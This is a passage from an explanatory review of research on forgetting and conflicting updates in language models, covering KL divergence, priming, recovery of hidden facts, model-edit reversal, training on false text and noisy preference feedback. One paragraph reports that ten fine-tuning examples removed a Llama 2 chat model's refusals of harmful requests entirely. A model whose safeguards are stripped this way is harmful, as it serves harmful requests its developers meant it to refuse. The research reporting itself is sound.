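Another possibility is that forgetting depends on how much an update changes the model's outputs, whether or not it contradicts anything. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, defend this view. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

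KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the original model gives to answer i, and qᵢ is the updated model's probability for the same answer. KL is zero if the two models agree, and becomes large when the updated model gives little probability to answers the original favoured. Shenfeld and colleagues average KL over prompts from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any old training data.

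For the museum that moved its closing day, the original model gave Monday 94% and each other day 1%. If the updated model gives Tuesday 94% and each other day 1%, the KL is 4.2. If the original model had no information and gave each day one chance in seven, the KL to the same final probabilities is 2.0. The distance explanation therefore also predicts that contradictions usually do more damage, because they usually move the model further. The disagreement is about whether a contradictory update does more damage than a novel one that moves the model equally far.

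Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at this explanation by comparing two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six general benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. They also compared the two methods on a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can, testing how well it could still open and close drawers.

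RL starts from answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised answers can be much further from what the model would produce. To check that this was the important difference, the researchers trained the model only on its own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones. This preserved older abilities about as well as full RL. A method that used both correct and incorrect answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

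Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues did their most detailed tests on a small image network. They first trained it to classify clothes and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothes.

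One set of supervised labels gave 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The original network had learned to spread its answers over all five correct digits, so training on these labels changed its answers a lot. The labels didn't contradict what it had learned, since 0 was already a correct answer for an even digit, but the network still forgot more about the clothing images than it did under RL.

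Across roughly 500 runs per method, a curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, and measures of change in hidden activity for 52% to 55%. This agrees with the two-item linear model, where the smallest weight change was not the one that protected the other answer.

Supervised training caused less forgetting than RL when it used correct labels calculated to keep the network as close as possible to its original outputs. This is good evidence that the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm, at least in that network. In the language models, KL divergence from the original model accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

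*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL produced less forgetting and smaller KL than supervised fine-tuning, but it found a weaker relationship between the two measures. Across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. A larger KL sometimes went with less forgetting. The KL estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation, but the result makes it hard to treat this relationship as a general law. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL on the new task damages old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

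They also did not test contradictory facts. RL would be a poor way to teach the museum's new closing day, because a model that says "Tuesday" 1% of the time gives a correct answer to reinforce only about once in a hundred attempts. If the probability were one in a million, there would be almost no correct answers to reinforce. A maths problem can be solved in many acceptable ways, but only one new closing day is correct, so there are fewer nearby solutions for training to reach.

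The distance explanation fits some of Clemente and colleagues' results. KL is an average over prompts, so ten contradictions and a thousand would produce similar values if the model learned them equally thoroughly, and they did similar damage. The candidate-neuron result is harder to explain this way. Two models learned the same ten contradictions almost perfectly, yet one got 59.6% of the old facts right, while the other, trained with plain fine-tuning, got 10.7%. KL could explain this only if plain fine-tuning had moved the probabilities much further, for example by making the model far more certain of the new answers. The researchers didn't measure KL, so we can't tell from their results whether it explains the difference.

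### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would start with two copies of a model that has learned 2,000 old facts and 1,000 newer ones. One copy would then be trained on statements that contradict the newer facts, and the other on 1,000 novel facts with the same sentence patterns and possible answers. Both would use the same learning rate and batch size. Every few steps, researchers would save a checkpoint of each copy, measure KL divergence on the prompts used to train that copy, and test it on the 2,000 old facts.

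They could then compare checkpoints at which the two copies had moved equally far. If both had lost about the same number of old facts, distance would be enough to explain the loss. If the copy trained on contradictions had consistently lost more, contradiction would have an effect beyond that of distance.

Such matches are possible because a model's top answer can change after a fairly small shift in its probabilities. Suppose a model starts at 94% for Monday, and training stops when it gives Tuesday 48%, Monday 47% and each other day 1%. Tuesday is already the top answer, but KL is only 0.6, well below the 2.0 for the fully learned novel fact. The researchers could therefore find comparable checkpoints in the two runs without training either copy for unusually long.

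Running the same test with 10 and 100 facts would also show whether a small set of novel facts can do as much damage as a small set of contradictions. The test could also vary how confident the model was in the old answers. If the distance explanation is right, contradicting an answer the model gives 40% of the time should do less harm than contradicting one it gives 94% of the time.

If distance explains the damage, developers could train models on contradictions fairly safely by making small changes and stopping early. If contradictions do extra damage at the same distance, those precautions wouldn't be enough, and developers would have more reason to find conflicts before training. Clemente and colleagues propose doing this with a detector they built.

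### When a new answer leaks into other questions

A test of old facts can show that an answer is wrong but not where it came from. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) examines one possible source, which it calls priming, in which a word from a new text starts to appear in answers to unrelated questions.

In one case, the Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on a passage about hurricanes that linked joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand and human skin, and it completed a sentence about polluted water by describing it as often a muddy brown but sometimes vermilion.

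The passage belongs to Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 texts written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs and foods such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "ramen". The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. The researchers can therefore vary the text a model learns from while keeping the keyword and the unrelated test prompts the same.

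Sun and colleagues studied each text in a separate training run. They inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, with ordinary training data in the other seven places. For each test prompt, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged these ratios to get a priming score:

priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

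If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rose from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio would be 100, but the model would still rarely give that answer. A high score therefore means a large relative change, which may or may not produce many wrong answers. The researchers confirmed that the models used the keyword more often when scores were higher.

They also tried to predict priming before training, using eight measurements that included the text's length, its readability and the model's average loss on it. The best predictor was the probability that the model gave the keyword when it appeared in the text. Training tended to cause priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in two sizes of PaLM 2 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families.

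A keyword can have a low probability without contradicting anything, for example because the text describes an invented situation or is a jumble of words. The result therefore fits the idea that the size of the change matters. To reach a probability of 50%, a word that starts at one in a thousand needs its score to rise by about 6.9 relative to the alternatives, while a word that starts at one in a million needs a rise of about 13.8.

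Some evidence suggests that surprise is only part of the explanation. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* compared ordinary statements, scrambled text and facts that conflicted with common knowledge. The conflicting facts caused significantly more priming than either of the others, and the models remembered them for tens of thousands of training steps. The models forgot the scrambled text much sooner, although it should also be surprising. It may be harder for a model to learn a reusable association from scrambled text than from a coherent false statement.

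Priming was strongest within a theme. A text about vermilion affected answers to other questions about colours much more than answers to questions about countries or jobs, though it had a small effect on those too. When the researchers trained a model on two texts from different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone.

The effect Sun and colleagues found is milder than the general loss of facts in GPT-2 small. One likely reason is that seven of the eight examples in each of their batches were ordinary text, which would have helped correct unwanted changes. Clemente and colleagues trained their models on contradictions in a separate stage, with none of the old facts mixed in. The studies also measured different things, and a keyword can become a hundred times more likely while the correct answer stays the most likely one.

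Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming by 50% to 95% while still letting the model learn the new text. The first adds intermediate wording, or "stepping stones", to the training text to make the keyword less surprising. The second calculates the usual weight changes, discards the largest and applies the rest. This is the reverse of a common pruning method, which keeps the largest changes, but it worked in all three model families.

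The effects of a conflicting fact may also be removable after training. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* reports that a series of sparse updates, which change only some of the weights, largely erased these otherwise long-lasting effects. The models could still learn normally afterwards.

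## Whether the old answer is erased, hidden or kept

GPT-2 small stopped giving most of its old answers after contradictory training, but a wrong answer isn't enough to tell what happened to the old one. Training may have erased the old answer, leaving no information about it in the weights. The information may instead still be in the weights, but the question no longer brings it out. A model can also keep both answers, each with a substantial probability, so that a change of wording may change which one it gives.

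Suppose a model used to say that a museum closes on Mondays and now says Tuesdays. A tester can check whether it holds both answers by rewording the question and comparing the probabilities of the two days. If Tuesday has 55% and Monday 40%, the old answer is still a strong alternative. To test whether the old answer is stored but the model can't retrieve it, the tester can try to bring Monday back without teaching that fact again, perhaps by retraining the model on the old closing days of other museums. If Monday returns, the information was still in the weights. Erasure is harder to establish, because another method might succeed where the first one failed. The best evidence would be that several methods fail and that the model relearns the fact no faster than a model that never knew it.

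### Recovery without reteaching

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a recovery test of this kind in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 others. The facts about the new people did not contradict those about the old ones.

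Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then took checkpoints from this stage and trained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and 96% at the end of the stage. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the other half, so the model must have kept them. This is stronger evidence than the rapid relearning in Hetherington and Seidenberg's network, which was retrained on the same sums it was tested on.

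Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply its knowledge to the task. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the original question training, apparently undoing it. At that point the gradients for the old and new questions were opposed, so training signals can conflict even when the facts are compatible. The layers nearest the input seem to matter most. Freezing them raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%.

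The same researchers found a similar pattern in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. Ten training examples that recast it as an obedient agent reduced its safety score, based on how often it resisted harmful requests, from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge because the refusals taught the behaviour that the test measured, and ten examples might be enough to teach a model to refuse almost anything.

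Neither result shows what happens to a contradicted fact. If the model had learned a new university for each person in the earlier training data, retraining it on some of their original universities might or might not bring back the rest.

### Twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one at a time. Most of the facts conflicted with what the model had already learned. In one, a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C, whereas real metals melt when they warm up. For each fact, the researchers trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before going on to the next.

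The study compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked it to state the fact, while others required it to use the fact, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to conclude that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated when Zorvathine melts. Even under lenient grading, the original model got only 4% of the questions right, but it got 91% right when the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt.

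After the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, in which the model learns to match a copy of itself that can see the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the copy wrote the training answers in advance. When the model being trained wrote the answers and the copy supplied the target probabilities, accuracy was 27% or 31%, depending on the loss function. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when they train on their own outputs. Both kinds of distillation still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples.

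Varied examples might help because they teach each fact more thoroughly, or because they do less damage to facts the model already has. To find out, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the two kinds of training independently. They did this for 24 starting facts with three random seeds each. Strict accuracy on the starting fact was:

| How the model learned the ten later facts | Starting fact taught with repeated statements | Starting fact taught with varied examples |
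|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

The form of the later training made a difference of 37.6 percentage points, compared with −2.4 points for the form of the original training. The second difference is small enough to be noise, so learning a fact from varied examples did little to protect it from the later training.

The size of the updates may explain some of this. O'Neill and colleagues report that 24 training steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more overall than 24 steps on varied examples, and they did not control for the difference. Repetition may also help explain why ten contradictory sentences damaged GPT-2 small so much.

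Overlap between the adapters seems less important. When the researchers added a penalty that made successive adapters use more separate input directions, average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. However, overlap was already close to zero without the penalty, so there was little to remove. The researchers also measured overlap between sets of weights, whereas interference in the two-item model depended on overlap between the items' inputs.

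The experiment can't show that contradiction caused the forgetting. Most of the twenty facts conflicted with the model's original knowledge, but they were separate claims rather than successive versions of one claim, so the losses among them were damage to unrelated facts. O'Neill and colleagues report no control in which the model learned twenty invented facts that conflicted with nothing, and such facts might have displaced one another just as badly.

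### What remained of the forgotten facts

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for traces of the facts that the model could no longer use. For each fact they took one standard sentence and measured its log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that sentence. They then calculated how much of the original gain remained:

share of gain retained = (log-probability now − log-probability before learning) / (log-probability just after learning − log-probability before learning)

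With repeated statements, the model got every question about a fact wrong under strict grading in 54 cases, where a case is one fact in one of three runs. In these cases the model retained a median of 69% of the gain.

The 69% is a share of the gain in log probability, not of the probability itself. Suppose the natural log of the sentence's probability rises from −40 to −10 when the model learns the fact. If 69% of that gain remains, the log probability ends at −19.3. The model has then kept a clear trace of its training, because the sentence is about a billion times as likely as it was originally. But it has also lost a lot, because the sentence is about 11,000 times less likely than it was just after learning.

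Some of that trace might come from the sentence format rather than from knowledge of the fact. The later facts used the same two formats, so training on them could make any sentence in those formats more likely. One way to check would be to compare the probability of the standard sentence with that of a copy that gives a different melting point. If the model had kept the fact, the version with the right temperature should still be more likely.

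The model gave 327 wrong answers about these 54 cases, and 225 of them (68.8%) contained content from a fact it had learned later. (The paper's main text mentions only the newest fact, but the appendix, which gives the counts, includes any later one.) This resembles the priming that Sun and colleagues found, where a newly learned word appeared in answers to unrelated questions. A question about an earlier fact seems to have brought out a later one instead, which suggests interference with recall.

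General damage to the model is another possible explanation. After it learned twenty facts from varied examples, its average score on 100 questions testing maths, general knowledge and the ability to follow formatting instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy in using unfamiliar facts supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%. But it could still do most of the reasoning when the researchers put the twenty learned facts back in the prompt, correctly answering 77.4% of the questions that required using them.

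These checks used the models trained on varied examples, while the evidence of hidden facts comes from models trained on repeated statements, which forgot far more and may also have had more general damage. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for lost access is indirect, since it rests on the likelihood of one sentence per fact, and that they did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered. A more direct test would use Zheng and colleagues' method, retraining the model to answer questions about half of the forgotten facts and then asking about the other half.

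### Two biographies for one person

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave models two answers to the same question. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that changed either the university or the employer. For example, Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The models trained on both versions in the same stage, with nothing to indicate that either replaced the other, so the experiment tests the effect of inconsistent data rather than of a changed fact.

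For comparison, Pham and colleagues trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory biographies. They then used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. From these probabilities they calculated entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability. With a base-2 logarithm, an even split between two words gives an entropy of 1.

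As the two copies of GPT-2 XL processed a prompt such as the start of Cavalli's biography, their entropy fell together until about layer 40 of 48. It then kept falling towards zero in the copy with consistent biographies, but rose towards 1 in the copy with conflicting ones. Three other models showed a similar pattern. The competition between the two answers therefore becomes visible in the final layers, but the answers may come from information stored in earlier layers, where the logit lens is less reliable.

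Patching tests which parts of a model influence its choice by running the model on a prompt and replacing one component's output with the output from another run. Pham and colleagues took cases where the model gave the answer from the second biography and inserted the output of an attention layer from the consistent copy, which was trained on only the first biography. Attention layers bring in information from earlier words in the text, and each contains many smaller units called heads.

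In another method, they used only the conflicted model. They found the 30 heads that contributed most to the first answer and multiplied their output by five. Both methods counted a success when the model switched to the first answer. The researchers ran the tests on the invented people and on DynamicQA, a dataset about real subjects, to which they added conflicting statements:

| Model | One layer patched, invented people | One layer patched, real subjects | Heads amplified, invented people | Heads amplified, real subjects |
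|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

A successful patch from the consistent copy shows that the layer can change the choice, but not that the conflicted model still stored the first answer, because the patch may have supplied it. Amplifying the model's own heads is better evidence, since the signal was already inside the model, but multiplying 30 carefully chosen heads by five is a strong intervention. A useful control would be trying to push the model towards a university that appeared in neither biography. If that worked just as often, the method would be weak evidence of what the model had kept.

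The lower success rates on real subjects suggest that competing answers are harder to separate when a model has seen them in many contexts. Pham and colleagues found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers for these subjects. They also looked for a group of heads that handled conflicts in general, but patching the heads that mattered in at least half the cases switched at most 51.5% of answers about invented people and 29.3% about real subjects. They think it more likely that separate circuits produce the competing answers and that the stronger signal determines the output.

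### Reversing a model edit

Model editing methods alter selected weights to change one fact that a model states. ROME changes a single layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several. Both edit the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each position in the text separately. Their designers assumed that this part stored the facts. If an edit overwrote the old fact, that fact should be hard to recover without teaching it to the model again.

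Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover the old facts by switching off some of the edited weights. They multiplied the weights by a mask of ones and zeros, in which each zero removes a weight. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits to restore the old answers while removing few weights. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

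Across three models and both editing methods, the mask made the old answer more likely than the new one for 68% to 82% of unseen edits, up from at most 7.2% before masking. The researchers hadn't fitted the mask to these facts, so it couldn't have contained the old answers. In most cases, the masks removed less than about 10% of the layer's weights. Masking also worked on types of fact absent from the mask's training, at rates of 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

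Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old knowledge. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increases the edited layer's contribution to the answer to about 35 times its normal size, and later attention layers respond strongly to it. On average, the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 87%, while the original model gave the old answer 4.5%. The later feed-forward layers behave much as they did before the edit. When the mask removes the unusually strong attention response, the old answer often returns.

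The same mask also hindered new edits, reducing ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues describe the masked weights as necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits still worked, so "important" would be more accurate.

One mask probably works on so many edits because the same algorithm produced them all. Pham and colleagues found no comparable shared mechanism for conflicts that came from ordinary training. ROME and MEMIT also leave most layers untouched, so it is less surprising that old information survives. Fine-tuning can change every layer, so Holmov and colleagues' result doesn't show that a fine-tuned model also keeps its old answers.

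### Repeated false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used ordinary training to contradict facts that models had already learned well. They continued training Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 subjects. The text imitated news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other styles, and the researchers varied how much of it was false. A false text might give Marseille as the capital of France.

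When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. They did so 27% to 33% of the time when half the text was false, and more than 55% of the time when 90% or more was false, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match these results.) Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version, and this share changed little as the false text increased, so the models mostly exchanged the true answer for the false one.

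The model's answer often stayed stable for a long time and then changed rapidly. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold. A simpler possibility is that the old answer's lead had been shrinking steadily before the switch, as in the softmax example.

The effect was again clearest in the final layers. In the 3-billion-weight model trained only on false text, the true and false answers had similar average scores in the middle layers, but the false answer was 7.3 points ahead at the last of the 36 layers. When half the text was false, its final lead was only 1.5 points. When the model was asked which animal runs fastest, "cheetah" scored higher until about layer 28, when "tiger" overtook it.

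Patching a clean model's internal state into the retrained model restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well when the retrained model preferred the false answer more strongly. Churina and colleagues conclude that the training overwrote factual knowledge, though they also suggest that it may have disrupted the final choice of answer without destroying the stored knowledge. Their results are compatible with both explanations. Successful patching doesn't prove that the retrained model still had the fact, because the clean model could have supplied it. Nor does failed patching prove that the fact was erased.

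To separate the effect of contradiction from that of further training, Churina and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-weight model on the same schedule without false statements. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell by about 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints. The models of that size trained with false text had average scores 0.12 to 0.16 below their starting score of 0.529. Churina and colleagues describe the control's loss as much milder, but at this size the two losses are about the same. The 7-billion-weight models trained with false text lost more, 0.21 to 0.27, but had no control. The false statements clearly changed the answers they targeted, but the evidence that they caused the wider loss of commonsense reasoning is weak.

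### When the answer changes with the wording

A model behaves in a fragmented way if it gives different answers to equivalent questions. Clemente and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 small, which often failed to give the new answer when they reworded a statement it had learned. It is unknown whether the model went back to the old answer in those cases.

O'Neill and colleagues found a related gap between stating a fact and using it. After a model learned one fact from repeated statements, its lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher than its strict score. It often said that Zorvathine melts in the cold but failed to work out what would happen to the vessel. When the model learned from varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statements for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

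In *Layer of Truth*, models trained on false English text increasingly gave the false answer to English questions. They also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, but more of their Russian answers matched neither the correct answer nor the false one. The false answer had therefore not fully carried over to Russian, though this doesn't mean that the correct one survived there. In an English example about hockey, the model replaced "puck" with "ball" when answering a direct question and a true-or-false question, but often produced malformed text when the prompt required a strict format.

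Holmov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xie and colleagues in which edited models reverted to their original knowledge when given prompts designed to provoke this. The mask experiment doesn't demonstrate this kind of fragmentation, because the old answers came back only after the researchers had altered the weights.

With the conflicting biographies, fragmentation is inferred from the model's internal probabilities. In GPT-2 XL, the probabilities of the two answers differed by an average of 27 percentage points for prompts taken from the training biographies and about 36 points for two other wordings, so the wording affected how strongly the model preferred one answer. A model that always gives its most likely answer would still be consistent if the same university were more likely each time. Pham and colleagues don't report how often the more likely university changed with the wording, but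 they could find out by comparing each person's answers across the wordings they already tested.

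## Feedback that disagrees with itself

People's ratings often conflict without one correcting the other, like the paired biographies in Pham and colleagues' experiment. One user gives an answer a thumbs-up, another gives it a thumbs-down, and both ratings go into the next update. What the model learns depends on the loss function, the order of the ratings and the reason people disagreed.

### What training settles on

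Suppose ten people rate an answer. Seven give it +1, three give it −1, and a model has to predict the rating with one number, w. Under squared error, the average loss is 0.7(w − 1)² + 0.3(w + 1)². Its slope is 2w − 0.8, so the loss is lowest at w = 0.4, which is the mean of the ten ratings but not a rating anyone gave.

With cross-entropy, the −ln p loss of language models, a model instead learns to predict the frequencies of the ratings. If p is the predicted probability of a positive rating, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.7. A model that predicted 99% would have an average loss of 1.39, compared with 0.61 at 70%. Further training can't improve on the 0.7/0.3 prediction unless the input contains something that distinguishes the seven people from the three, such as their profession.

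A 70% prediction describes the ratings well, but it doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give. If the chatbot samples its answers in these proportions, it gives the minority's favourite three times in ten, regardless of who is asking. If it always gives the majority's favourite, the minority never gets the answer it prefers.

### Why the output keeps moving

At the best value of w, the pulls from positive and negative ratings cancel only on average. A learner that updates after every rating still moves each time. A simple version of such an update is:

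new w = (1 − η) × old w + η × y

Here y is the latest rating and η is the learning rate. Suppose the ratings are independent and each has variance s². Each step multiplies the old variance of w, V, by (1 − η)² and adds η²s² from the new rating. In the long run these effects balance, so V = (1 − η)²V + η²s², which gives:

long-run variance = ηs² / (2 − η)

If +1 and −1 are equally common, the mean is 0 and s² is 1. The standard deviation of w is then 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.58 at 0.5. More ratings don't reduce this spread, because each new rating has the same weight as the one before it had when it arrived.

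A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.07, but the learner responds slowly when opinion really changes. At a rate of 0.1, twenty positive ratings in a row move w from 0 to 0.88. At 0.01, the same change takes about 210 ratings.

The order of the ratings therefore matters a great deal. If twenty negative ratings follow the twenty positive ones, w ends at −0.77 at the higher rate, even though the forty ratings average zero. Real ratings often arrive in runs like these, for example because users in one country are awake at the same time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists annotator drift, a change over time in how raters apply labels, as a common source of error. The update rule responds to drift the same way as to a real change in what people want.

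Averaging 100 independent ratings before each step reduces the standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.023, which may be partly why Cursor needs large batches to train Composer. But if half the users want short answers and half want long ones, a large batch only makes the learner settle more steadily on the average.

The swings also affect other answers. In the linear model, an item that has an overlap of 0.6 with the disputed item moves 0.6 times as far. At a learning rate of 0.1, its output has a standard deviation of 0.14, even if everyone agrees about that item.

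### From comparisons to scores

Developers often ask people to choose between two answers, because choosing is easier than giving a consistent mark. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these choices to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

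Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A to B. If 90% of people prefer A, its score should be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20, above B's. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers the share favouring A to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% and the gap to 1.05. Flipping 40% lowers the share to 58% and the gap to 0.32. A scores higher than B as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

The smaller gap also affects the next stage, where developers normally train the model to maximize the reward minus a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. If A and B start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 1, the fully trained model gives A 90% of the time with the original gap and 74% of the time with the smaller one.

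Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested what flipped labels do in practice. They used comparisons of dialogue answers and of summaries. In their reward-model tests, a language model wrote 20 answers, the reward model picked the best, and GPT-5 judged whether it beat the language model's default answer. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. There, GPT-5 compared the model's answers before and after preference training. The win rates with the standard versions of both methods were:

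| Method and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model, Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model, Qwen3 1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Qwen3 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
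| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen3 1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

In every row, the second 20% of flips did more damage than the first. One explanation is that picking the best of 20 answers depends on the order of the scores. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores without reversing them on average, but in a finite dataset chance can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one. The first column also contains noise. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy.

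Some preferences don't fit a set of scores even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose Anna ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, the scores would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, though the actual split is always two to one.

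Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if there are no cycles. It also proves that, if at least three people rank the answers according to a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This second result is limited, because one cycle among thousands of possible answers is enough to satisfy the theorem, and that cycle might involve only answers that a chatbot would rarely give.

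A cycle among likely answers could make repeated training unstable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that randomness in training would probably give one of the tied answers a slightly higher score, and RLHF would then favour it although it is no better than the others. If the developer trained a new reward model on next month's comparisons, it might score a different answer highest.

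### Mistakes, tastes and missing opinions

The flipped-label experiments treat disagreement as error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets that kept each person's choices. Four people judged each of the 10,000 pairs of answers in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, people strongly preferred opposite answers.

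The researchers then read a sample of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common reason was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Other reasons included vague questions, formatting and how to refuse a request. Mistakes in the answers, which one rater might notice and another miss, contributed to only 14% and 24% respectively. These shares overlap because a disagreement could have several causes.

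Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair of answers and others on every individual choice. For MultiPref pairs on which people agreed, the model trained on majorities gave the preferred answer an average probability of 79%, while the model trained on individual choices gave it 67%. In theory, training on individual choices should lower a model's confidence mainly on divisive pairs, but neither model's scores identified those pairs. Using a small score gap to detect disagreement worked slightly worse than guessing.

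The frequency result applies to pairs the model trained on, but these pairs were new, so the model had to recognise from the text that people would disagree. A single score per answer also makes disagreement hard to express, because a small gap between two scores could mean that everyone finds the answers equally good or that half the people strongly prefer one and half the other. Models that predicted a spread of ratings did somewhat better. The best scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

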